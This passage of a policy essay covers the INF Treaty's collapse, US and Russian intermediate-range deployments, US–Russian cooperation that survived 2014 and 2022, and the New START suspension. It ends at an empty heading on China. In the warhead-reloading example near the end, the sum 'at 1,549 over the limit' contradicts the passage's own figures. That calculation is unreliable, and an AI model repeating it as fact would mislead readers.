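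The American reading of the text was probably right. But the Russians could not see the difference from outside, and the Congressional Research Service notes that earlier arms agreements had required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on an island off California. The test showed that a land-based Mk-41 could fire the missile once engineers had equipped it to, but not that the Romanian launchers could do the same.

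### China's missiles

In 1987 neither government had worried much about other countries' missiles of this class. Twenty years later Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy such missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. In 2007 Russia proposed at the United Nations that every country with missiles of this range should join the ban. The United States backed the idea in a joint statement, but no other country joined.

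In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles and that about 95% of them would violate the treaty if China were a party. On those figures, China would have had to destroy about 1,900 missiles to join, more than the Soviet Union destroyed. Those missiles include the DF-21 and the DF-26, which both have anti-ship versions. Both can reach American bases in Japan, and the DF-26 can also reach Guam.

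The 95% figure overstates the military gap. The treaty did not limit the sea- and air-launched missiles the United States could aim at China, and the United States had thousands of Tomahawks. China had invested in land-based missiles because it could not match the American navy and air force. Supporters of American land-based missiles replied that truck-mounted launchers on islands would be cheaper than destroyers, harder to find, and would free the ships for other work.

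This difference in forces also explains why China would not join. Yang Jiechi, its senior diplomat, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2019 that China developed its forces strictly for defence and opposed extending the treaty to other countries. Chinese officials added that these missiles were based on China's own territory. A global ban would have eliminated most of China's missile force, while the United States and Russia would have given up nothing beyond what the treaty already banned. Nobody offered China limits on American ships and bombers in exchange.

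### Why the United States left

From 2014 to 2016 the Obama administration said it wanted to bring Russia back into compliance, and it thought the treaty still served American interests. In October 2016 it called the first meeting of the Special Verification Commission in 16 years, which took place that November and made no progress. Russia deployed the missile in December, according to American reports.

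The Trump administration at first took the same approach. In 2017 the defence secretary, James Mattis, warned that the violation could erode other agreements, though he did not think it gave Russia a "significant military advantage". On 8 December 2017, the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, the administration announced sanctions on the companies involved and began research on a conventional missile. The treaty permitted research, and the administration promised to lift the sanctions and stop the research if Russia complied. The commission met again the following week but achieved nothing.

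Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing both Russia's violation and China's absence from it. The formal steps that followed concerned only Russia. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August.

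The timing suggests that the United States left the treaty because of Russia. China's missiles had been a known problem since at least 2007, yet the United States had stayed in for more than a decade. Leaving over China alone would also have alarmed the European allies, whom the treaty protected. With a Russian breach on record, NATO could hold Moscow solely responsible for the treaty's end.

Other evidence suggests that China made Washington less eager to save the treaty. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had argued in the Wall Street Journal in 2011 that the United States should widen the treaty or leave it because of countries such as China and Iran. Washington did not publicly accuse Russia until three years later. On 3 August 2019, a day after the treaty ended, the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place land-based missiles in Asia, preferably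 within months. NATO said it had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The Russian violation gave the United States legal grounds and allied support for leaving, but the missiles it wanted to build were at least as useful against China. It is impossible to know whether Trump would have stayed in the treaty if Russia had scrapped the 9M729.

Russia had its own reasons to want the treaty gone, including China. It could have withdrawn openly under the supreme interests clause. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia may have stayed in to delay an American response while it finished the missile. Coats went further, arguing that Russia wanted to keep the United States constrained while secretly building missiles to threaten Europe. Because the United States left first, it publicly gave up its own restraint, and Russia never had to admit to a violation.

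### American launchers in Asia

The US Army's new Typhon launcher is a truck-drawn derivative of the Mk-41 and fires Tomahawk missiles. The army took it to the Philippines for exercises in April 2024 and left it there. Gomez (2026), in *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*, reported plans to send more. In May 2026 the army fired a Tomahawk from a Typhon during a Philippine exercise, according to Chavez (2026), in *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*.

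Typhon first went to Japan in September 2025, and Beijing objected, according to Chavez (2025) in *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan*. It returned in 2026 for an exercise at Kanoya in the south-west. Its Tomahawks can fly up to 1,600 kilometres, which made it the longest-range ground-based weapon in the country, according to Xinhua's *Russia warns Japan over U.S. Typhon missile deployment* (2026). By late October the system was in storage at Kadena, an American air base on Okinawa. Sputnik reported that, according to Japanese officials, the United States did not consider this a permanent deployment and would not station an operating unit there. Kadena's mayor, Hiroshi Toyama, had protested that without an end date the storage could become permanent, according to Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026).

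China's foreign ministry called Typhon a strategic offensive weapon that threatened the balance in the region. But a Typhon battery has only 16 missiles, four on each of its four launchers, while the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had about 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range ballistic missiles. Still, Okinawa is only about 800 kilometres from Shanghai, and Chinese planners have to consider how many more batteries the United States might deploy.

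### Europe, Oreshnik and the end of Russia's moratorium

After the treaty ended, President Vladimir Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of this class in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020, Putin also proposed mutual inspections. Western inspectors would check that Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, had no 9M729s, and Russian inspectors would examine the Aegis Ashore launchers. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, notes that the United States had become willing to discuss limits and transparency measures by January 2022. The United States broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

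In November 2024 Russia struck a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile, armed with inert projectiles instead of explosives. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, puts its range at around 3,500 kilometres with several warheads, and reports the US government's view that it derives from the earlier RS-26. Russia had flown the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in one test and 2,050 in others. Under the treaty a ballistic missile's longest test flight determined its class, so the RS-26 counted as an intercontinental missile and was not banned. American senators had noticed this gap in 1988, and Reagan's officials had conceded it.

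Russia declared its moratorium over on 4 August 2025, saying that the conditions for observing it had disappeared (TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*). It cited Typhon's appearances in the Philippines and Australia, and American plans to send Typhon and Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile, to Germany in 2026 (Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium*, 2025). The announcement probably changed little in practice. Russia already had four battalions of 9M729s by 2019, according to the United States, and Putin had announced on 1 August 2025 that Oreshnik was in serial production.

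Russia then moved Oreshnik closer to NATO. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). The following month RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, carried a Belarusian statement describing the missile as guarding the western edge of Russia's alliance.

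The American deployment in Germany fell through. In May 2026 Trump announced cuts to US forces there, which Germans took as the end of the plan. The Pentagon reportedly worried that the missiles would provoke Russia (ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026)). In July Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that Germany would buy Tomahawks instead, and German officials said the purchase would include Typhon launchers (Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026)). If the sale goes through, Germany, which was never bound by the INF Treaty's limits on possession, will own the kind of missile that the treaty was meant to remove from Europe. A new agreement between only Washington and Moscow would not cover Germany's missiles.

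Moscow still tries to use arms talks as leverage against American deployments, as it did when it walked out of negotiations in 1983. In September 2026 its foreign ministry warned that American missiles in Europe, particularly in Norway, would destroy the basis for talks on strategic stability, according to Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026).

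## What survived between Russia and the West after 2014 and 2022

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. After the annexation, Western governments mostly cut political and military contacts. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia, the Pentagon called off exercises and staff talks, and the other G8 members resumed meeting as the G7. Research and regional cooperation largely continued. Western governments cut much of that cooperation in 2022, but they still run the International Space Station with Russia and are building the ITER fusion reactor with it. One of the most useful arrangements, joint work to protect Russian nuclear material from theft, had already ended after the annexation of Crimea, the smaller of the two shocks.

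| Arrangement | After Crimea | After the full-scale invasion | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | Kept | Kept | Agreed through 2030 |
| Military line over Syria | Opened in 2015 | Kept | Little left for it to do |
| ITER fusion reactor | Kept | Kept | Russia still a full member |
| Iran nuclear deal | Concluded in 2015 with Russia | Talks on reviving it failed | UN sanctions back since 2025 |
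| Nuclear security work | Mostly over by 2015 | Remaining joint forum paused | Plutonium agreement also dead |
| Strategic stability dialogue | Launched only in 2021 | Suspended by Washington | Moscow setting conditions for talks |
| Arctic Council | Kept | Boycotted by the other seven members | Partly restored |
| CERN's agreement with Russia | Kept | Ended in November 2024 | Link with one institute near Moscow remains |

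### The space station

Neither side can easily run the International Space Station alone. The large American solar arrays supply most of its electricity, including much of what the Russian segment uses, and American gyroscopes keep it pointing the right way. Russian engines and cargo ships do most of the orbit-raising and debris avoidance, and they take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit. An abrupt split would have endangered the crew and left a structure of more than 400 tonnes that neither country was ready to bring down safely.

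Controllers in Houston and Moscow kept working together on the International Space Station through the crises of 2014 and 2022. In April 2014 NASA told its staff to suspend contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. NASA had retired the space shuttle in 2011 and was paying Russia about $70 million for each astronaut's seat. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of space, suggested that the Americans use a trampoline to reach the station. In 2022, as head of the space agency Roscosmos, he asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended.

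By then the American company SpaceX had been flying astronauts for almost two years, so NASA no longer needed to buy Russian seats. In July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to swap seats without payment, so that if either country had to ground its spacecraft, the station would still have someone aboard who knew that country's equipment. A NASA spokesman gave TASS much the same reason when the agencies extended the swaps in November 2026. Roscosmos's current head, Dmitry Bakanov, said that the swaps would run until 2030 and that the Americans had asked for this, according to Anadolu's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı*. NASA's station manager had been less definite in August, when Sputnik reported him telling journalists that the agencies usually settle such flights 12 to 18 months ahead.

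In August 2025, Bakanov said the two countries would operate the station only until 2028. They moved the date to 2030 in July 2026, when NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, travelled to Baikonur for a launch, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Russia has since raised the possibility of continuing to 2032, and Turner's *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (2026) reports that NASA and Congress want to continue at least that long. The station's age may determine how long it can operate. Air has been leaking from the Russian segment for years, and the two agencies have quarrelled over the leaks.

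### Syria and Iran

In September 2015 Russia began bombing in Syria, where an American-led coalition was already carrying out air strikes against Islamic State. On 20 October the American and Russian defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety, which let officers at the American air operations centre in Qatar ring their counterparts at Hmeimim, the Russian air base in Syria. The Pentagon kept the text secret at Russia's request. It also insisted that the arrangement was not military cooperation, which Congress had restricted after Russia annexed Crimea.

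Russia announced that it was suspending its air-safety memorandum with the United States in April 2017, after American missiles hit a Syrian air base, and restored it within weeks. It announced another suspension that June, when an American fighter shot down a Syrian jet, but the top US general said officers from the two sides had still been talking in the hours since. Neither side could stop these calls for long without putting its own pilots at risk.

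The US-Russian military hotline in Syria did not prevent every clash. In February 2018 several hundred pro-government fighters, including Russian mercenaries, advanced on an American outpost near Khasham in eastern Syria. American officers called the Russians before and during the attack. The Russians denied having any forces there, and American aircraft and artillery killed scores of the attackers. The hotline stayed open after the invasion of Ukraine, although American commanders complained in 2023 that Russian pilots were ignoring the rules and harassing their drones. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the two air forces had far less reason to fly near each other.

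The US and Russian militaries opened another hotline in March 2022 to avoid accidents arising from the war in Ukraine. By that November, the United States had used it only once apart from tests, an American official told Reuters. No American pilots were flying over Ukraine, so the officers at each end had little to discuss day to day.

Russia's cooperation on Iran also survived the annexation of Crimea. The deal of July 2015 limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and that December Russia shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium out of Iran. Russia cooperated out of self-interest. It did not want an Iranian bomb or a war over one close to its southern border, and Russian companies hoped for business in Iran. The United States, not Russia, left the deal in 2018.

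In March 2022 Moscow did link talks on reviving the Iran nuclear deal to the war in Ukraine. It held up the talks by demanding written guarantees that sanctions over the war would not affect its trade with Iran, and said ten days later that it had received them. The talks failed that autumn over disputes between Iran and the Western governments. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, a step Russia rejects as void.

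### ITER and CERN

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France, meant to show that nuclear fusion can work as a source of energy. Evroux (2026), in *Nuclear fusion*, puts its construction cost at €18 billion to €22 billion and says it should be ready to run on full fusion fuel by 2039. The European Union covers 45.5% of that cost. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States each cover 9.1%, largely by making parts.

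The other ITER members have no legal way to remove Russia. The agreement's list of articles on EUR-Lex includes one on withdrawal and none on expulsion, and Article 24, in Garant's text of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, requires the consent of all parties to end the agreement early. When members of the European Parliament asked about reducing dependence on Russia, the EU energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a state leaves only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. The EU did shut Russia out of research programmes it controlled itself, including Horizon Europe, as Andersen (2026) notes in *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*.

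Money and engineering also protected Russia's place in ITER. Its 9.1% share of construction is worth between €1.6 billion and €2 billion on Evroux's figures. Russian factories make switchgear, superconductors and the resistors that protect the reactor's magnets. In November 2022, eight months into the war, Russia shipped one of the reactor's six giant magnets, which is nine metres wide, according to Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022). In *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025), a parliamentary question, the Swedish member Teodorescu Måwe calls Russia's membership deeply problematic but accepts that excluding one party would put the whole project at risk.

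Lapenko (2026), in *The unpeaceful atom*, makes the Ukrainian case against this exception, arguing that Russia gains access to technology with military uses through institutes that also work for its defence sector. RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier* supports part of this case, describing the state nuclear company, which makes ITER components, as an important supplier of conventional military technology for the war. Lapenko also argues that political will matters more than legal design, and cites CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as proof.

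CERN's agreement with Russia ran for five years at a time and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice (CERN, 2023). Russia was only an observer on the laboratory's council, so the member governments could decide without it. They suspended its observer status within two weeks of the 2022 invasion and said that June that they intended to let the agreement lapse. CERN's director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, described this as "leaving the door ajar" (Research Professional News, *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*). The governments confirmed the decision in December 2023, and the agreement ended on 30 November 2024.

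The delay gave CERN more than two years to hand Russian tasks to other people. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that CERN and its partners had to find 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments and another 50 million, spread over time, for equipment Russia had promised. CERN spends over a billion francs a year. Russia's share of ITER is worth roughly thirty times as much as the missing equipment.

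About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the war, and its later break with Russia affected some 500, according to The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024). CERN still accepts Russians employed outside Russia, and about 90 people found posts in Europe or the United States that let them stay. Doctoral students who had to leave kept access to their data for a year.

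CERN also kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow. JINR is formally an international body with 16 member countries, but nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff come from Russia. In June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted to end the agreement, short of the required two-thirds, according to unnamed sources in Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). Existing joint projects continue, but nobody may join them or start new ones.

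Some Russians welcomed the break with CERN. Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute, which employed most of the Russian specialists there, called it a "gift" that would bring trained people home, and forbade staff to return to CERN by way of Dubna. Yet in June 2026 the institute signed a cooperation agreement with ITER, the fusion project that Russia partly owns, according to ITER's *Member visit* (2026). A month later the institute's director led a delegation to the site.

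Lapenko is right that governments can cut off a scientific partner when they choose to. CERN's members could do so lawfully and without losing much, but ITER's members can't.

### Nuclear security, strategic talks and the Arctic

From the early 1990s the United States paid to dismantle Soviet weapons and to install fences, alarms and accounting systems at Russian nuclear sites. By 2014 Russia could afford to do this itself, and its security services disliked having Americans at sensitive sites. After Russia annexed Crimea, the US Energy Department restricted exchanges with Russian laboratories. In December 2014, Russian officials told their American counterparts that they would accept almost no further help. Neither government would soon notice any harm from ending the work. Ending it slightly raised the chance of a theft at some unknown date, which might harm a third country first.

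A related agreement required Russia and the United States each to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Putin suspended it in October 2016 and said Russia would resume it only if Washington lifted its sanctions, paid compensation for them and reduced its forces in the newer NATO states. Russia formally renounced the agreement in October 2025.

The strategic stability dialogue was newer and had produced less. Presidents Biden and Putin launched it in June 2021 to prepare for future arms control, and officials met privately a few times. The United States suspended it the day after the invasion. New START still capped both countries' arsenals, so the United States lost no immediate protection by suspending the talks, and continuing them might have suggested that the invasion changed little.

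In the Arctic Council, the eight Arctic states work together on issues such as pollution and shipping. The Council works by consensus and excludes military security, which helped it survive the 2014 crisis. In March 2022 the other seven members announced that they would stop attending, although Russia held the chair, and in June they resumed some projects without Russia. Russia, which has about half of the Arctic coastline, replied that decisions made in its absence were illegitimate. The seven lost access to Russian climate data, which seriously harmed research but was a loss they could bear for a few years. In 2024 working groups began meeting with Russia again, online. Norway and Russia had kept agreeing on Barents Sea fishing quotas every year because their fleets catch the same cod.

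### Four explanations for survival

Physical interdependence explains well why cooperation on the space station survived, but it did not preserve the ExoMars partnership. A European rover was due to leave for Mars in September 2022 on a Russian rocket, with a Russian platform to land it. The European Space Agency suspended the mission three weeks after the invasion and later ended the partnership, which delayed the launch to 2028 at the earliest. The mission had no crew, and the rover could be stored until a later launch. Dependence seems to protect a joint project mainly when a break would do immediate damage or when replacing the partner would cost a great deal, as at ITER.

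Immediate danger to both sides kept the US–Russia military deconfliction line for Syria open, as it had preserved the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. But such danger isn't required for cooperation to survive, because ITER continued even though stopping work in 2022 would have endangered nobody.

Most of the arrangements that survived were run by people who dealt with each other routinely and had a practical job to finish. Flight controllers could ignore Rogozin's threats, and Soviet and American naval officers had been just as businesslike after the invasion of Afghanistan. But the nuclear security specialists had also worked together for two decades, and they could not overrule their governments. Such people can keep a contact working once their governments have decided to spare it, and can perhaps supply arguments for sparing it.

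Low publicity is the weakest explanation for why some cooperation survived. Secrecy may have helped US–Russian military contacts over Syria, where neither government wanted to look like the other's partner. But the space station, one of the most famous joint projects in the world, kept operating, as did ITER, which publishes photographs of visiting Russian ministers. The strategic stability dialogue was discreet, yet Washington dropped it within a day of the 2022 invasion.

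The rules on ending the research projects also mattered. Thirteen governments wanted to break with Dubna but lacked the two-thirds majority they needed. ITER's other members would have had either to persuade Russia to leave or to abandon their own reactor. The strategic stability dialogue had no such rules, so either side could end it by not turning up.

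## New START's inspections and Russia's suspension, 2010–2023

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, New START was the only treaty still limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Both countries kept implementing it at first. Over the following year, Russia stopped observing nearly all of it except the numerical limits, citing American policy on Ukraine as a main reason.

### The limits

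Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague in April 2010, and it came into force in February 2011. Each country had seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. A third limit allowed each country 800 launchers and bombers in total, including empty launchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this limit was meant to stop either country from quickly expanding its deployed forces.

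START I, signed in 1991, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many an individual missile carried. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. Its rule for bombers was much looser and counted each one as a single warhead. The United States has kept its bombers' nuclear weapons in storage since 1992, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that up to 800 are available. Almost all of them fell outside the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

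### One inspection

A satellite can photograph silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Each country could use up to 10 of its 18 yearly inspections to count those warheads at bases with deployed missiles or bombers.

Gottemoeller's *New START*, written in 2010 by the treaty's chief American negotiator, explains how an inspection of a missile base would work. An American team would fly to Russia without revealing which base it wanted to see. It would name the base within four hours of landing, and an hour later no missile or mobile launcher could leave that base. The Russians would take the team there and tell it how many warheads were on each deployed missile. After hearing these numbers, the inspectors would choose a missile to check and watch it while a Russian crew prepared it and covered the warheads.

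The inspectors then counted the covered objects. They could look at the covers beforehand, and in some cases measure them. If the Russians said an object was a decoy or ballast, the Americans could use a radiation detector to confirm that it was not nuclear. This largely solved the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors could learn the number of warheads without seeing their design. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* set very detailed rules, even requiring inspectors to wear civilian clothes and at least two of them to speak the host's language.

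Inspecting one missile per visit can expose cheating if the visits are repeated. Suppose a country with 500 missiles secretly puts one extra warhead on 50 of them. If inspectors choose at random, each visit has a 10% chance of exposing a false declaration. The chance of exposing at least one is 65% over ten visits and 96% over thirty visits, which would take three years. The country would be taking that risk for 50 extra warheads, about 3% of the limit. These odds hold only if the host declares its numbers before it knows which missile the inspectors will choose, and cannot move missiles out of the way.

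Between visits, the two countries notified each other whenever a missile or bomber moved or changed status, which helped each side decide where to point its satellites. Under START I, the United States had permanently stationed a team outside the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk. New START required only that Russia give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* reports that the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, nearly six a day, by February 2023.

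### Surviving Crimea

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 had no visible effect on the inspections. The two countries carried out 328 in the nine years between the treaty's start and the pandemic, almost exactly the 36 a year they were together entitled to. Both met the treaty's limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

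New START gave Russians the same access in the United States that it gave Americans in Russia, unlike the nuclear security work that ended in the same period. The inspectors also had long experience keeping politics out of their work. Gottemoeller writes that under START I, the motto of inspectors on both sides was "It's not personal, it's about the treaty."

Political disagreement came closer to ending the treaty in 2020, as its ten-year term was running out. President Donald Trump offered a short extension if Russia would accept new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and within two weeks agreed with Putin to extend the treaty by the full five years it allowed, two days before it would have lapsed.

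### From a pause to a suspension

Both governments had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They began discussing a restart in mid-2021, and their joint commission last met that October, according to AP's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*.

At first, Russia and the United States kept to New START despite the invasion of Ukraine. Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on heightened alert days after the invasion began, but the two countries still exchanged their regular data in March. Russia also gave notice before it tested a new heavy missile, the Sarmat, on 20 April, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*.

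In June 2022 the United States ended its side of the pause, and in August it told Russia it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia refused and exempted all its sites under a clause meant for exceptional cases. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) gave travel as the main reason. Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and transit countries had tightened their visa rules, so Russian inspectors could not reach the United States, while American inspectors could still travel to Russia. The ministry also cited the pandemic, called the exemption temporary and said Russia remained "fully committed" to the treaty.

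American officials answered that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed, that their designated aircraft had workable routes and that they could also take commercial flights, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. They added that the exemption clause covered problems at particular sites, and that Russia had not named any. The airspace closures were real, but Russia never tested the American assurances by announcing an inspection. Its last announcement was on 25 February 2020, before the pandemic pause, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

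The joint commission was the natural place to settle questions about flights and visas. It was due to meet in Cairo at the end of November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting four days beforehand. Moscow first described this as a postponement, then refused to set a new date because of American support for Ukraine. Lawfare points out that the treaty required the meeting to take place within 45 days of the date first proposed. In January 2023, the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing both the inspections and the meeting.

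Russia now openly gave political reasons. On 8 February, the Russian Foreign Ministry ruled out any concession on the treaty until Washington reviewed its "hostile policy" (*Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction*, 2023). On 21 February, Putin told parliament that Russia was suspending the treaty but not withdrawing from it. Russia formally notified the United States a week later.

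### Russia's case and the American reply

In the speech, as reported in *From New START Freeze to Reasons for Ukraine Op* (Ekimenko, 2023), Putin complained that NATO expected Russia to carry out the treaty "as if there is no connection" between it and the war in Ukraine. He said that before Russia would discuss returning, it needed to know how the British and French arsenals would be taken into account. The Foreign Ministry gave its legal case the same day, in a statement reprinted by Seawaves. It said that the United States was in material breach of the treaty and that US pursuit of Russia's "strategic defeat" amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances.

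Some of Russia's complaints were about military security. In December 2022 Ukrainian drones had struck Engels, a base for Russian long-range bombers. Moscow said that the United States had given Ukraine technical and intelligence help to attack sites covered by the treaty, and called it "utterly cynical" to demand access to them. An inspector might notice damage or new air defences, and that information would be useful to an attacker. But this danger cannot explain the original refusal, because Russia had closed its bases to inspectors in August, four months before the Engels strikes. Under the treaty, the Americans also already had the coordinates and site plans of those bases.

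Russia's best technical complaint was an older one about how the United States had met the treaty's limits. The United States had altered some B-52 bombers and four missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines so that they could no longer carry or launch nuclear weapons. Russia said that it could not reliably verify these changes, and that the United States had wrongly stopped counting more than 100 launchers and bombers. In March 2023 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, so another 100 would have put it well over the limit. The United States replied that it had displayed the converted equipment and that Russia could examine it during inspections. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States could reopen the submarine tubes, though this would probably take months or years. The complaint therefore had some substance, but Russia gave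 up the means of pursuing it by refusing inspections and meetings.

On 14 March 2023 the United States told Russia that the suspension was "legally invalid", so Russia was still bound and each missed notification was a further violation. The American case looks stronger, because nothing in New START's limits or inspection rules depended on what either country did in other conflicts. Russia relied on the preamble, which speaks of mutual trust and "indivisible security", but a preamble mainly helps to interpret a treaty's obligations. Russia also weakened its argument by promising to keep the treaty's most important limits while claiming that the basis of the treaty had disappeared.

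### What stopped and what continued

| Part of the treaty | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | Promised to keep them | Kept them |
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly data | Stopped in February 2023 | Withheld from March 2023; published totals in May |
| Notices of movements and changes | Stopped in February 2023 | Withheld from June 2023 |
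| Data from missile test flights | Refused to discuss an exchange | Withheld |
| Joint commission | Refused to meet | Proposed an emergency session in March 2023 |

Russia also said it would keep announcing its long-range missile launches in advance under a separate 1988 agreement, and the United States did the same. Like the hotline, these notices take little effort and protect both sides, since an unannounced launch could look like the start of an attack. The United States also kept giving notice of major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement.

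Washington responded with what it called countermeasures rather than suspending the treaty in return. It told Moscow about them in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied again. In May 2023 it voluntarily published its main totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, though these were only a small part of the data it was withholding from Russia. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the countermeasures would ensure that Russia did not benefit from a treaty it refused to honour.

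The countermeasures did not persuade Russia to resume participation. The United States lost little by taking them, because Russia had already stopped its side of the exchange. But in June 2023 the United States revoked the Russian inspectors' visas and their aircraft's diplomatic clearance, which created the kind of travel barrier that Russia had complained of in August 2022. At that time, the United States had denied that such a barrier existed.

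### The clearest case of linkage

The ABM and INF treaties ended largely over the kinds of weapons they covered. Russia, however, openly attributed its suspension of New START to a dispute outside the treaty, and made its return depend on "general de-escalation" by Washington. The United States could not have met that condition by changing how it implemented the treaty.

Other explanations fit the events less well. Travel difficulties could have stopped inspections, but not the exchange of data. A large hidden build-up would have given Russia a strong reason to keep inspectors out, but American intelligence found no sign of one. Russia also does not seem to have found the treaty's limits a burden, since it promised to keep to them until the treaty expired in February 2026. The war alone did not make the suspension inevitable, because the treaty had worked in the first months after the invasion.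 Russia began to withhold cooperation as Western military aid grew and its war went badly.

Suspension suited this purpose better than withdrawal, which would have freed the United States to deploy more warheads. By suspending, Russia withheld the inspections and data that Washington valued while still benefiting from American restraint. It could also offer to resume both later in exchange for concessions.

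Russia may have hoped that suspending the treaty would reduce Western support for Ukraine, but the aid continued. Washington insisted on keeping arms control separate from the war, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the United States was ready to discuss strategic arms "irrespective of anything else." Washington had, however, set a narrower condition in September 2022, when it said that inspections had to resume before formal talks on a new treaty could begin, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. It dropped that condition in June 2023, when Sullivan offered talks, but Russia refused.

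### Fewer facts about much the same forces

Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. They were on 540 missiles and bombers, 160 fewer than the treaty allowed. American satellites could still check the number of missiles and bombers fairly well, but they could not confirm the number of warheads.

The State Department's report on 2023 found that Russia was violating the verification rules but did not find that it had exceeded the treaty's central limits, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The department was less sure about 2024. Its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but said Russia had probably been close to the 1,550 deployed warhead limit for much of the year and might at times have slightly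 exceeded it.

The total number of deployed warheads could change without any deliberate build-up. Warheads stop counting as deployed when a submarine's missiles are unloaded for long-term maintenance, and count again when the missiles are reloaded. Reloading 16 missiles with four warheads each would add 64 warheads, putting a country at 1,549 over the limit unless it removed warheads elsewhere. Under the treaty, Russia would have reported such changes as they happened, and inspectors could have checked a sample of its missiles. The U.S. State Department acknowledged that even this would not have removed all uncertainty.

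The possible excess was militarily minor. The department found no imbalance that endangered the United States and did not consider the violations a threat to national security. The loss of knowledge was more serious because it would get worse with time. The Deep Cuts Commission warned that each country would become less confident that the other was observing the warhead limit. Several types of Russian missile are thought to carry fewer warheads than they could, so Russia could deploy more warheads without building new missiles.

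The two countries also lost their regular forum for asking about anything suspicious. In December 2024, Russia again told the United States that it intended to keep to the limits, but it would not discuss American doubts about its numbers or provide information to settle them.

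## China's nuclear growth and the end of US–Russian limits, 2019–2026

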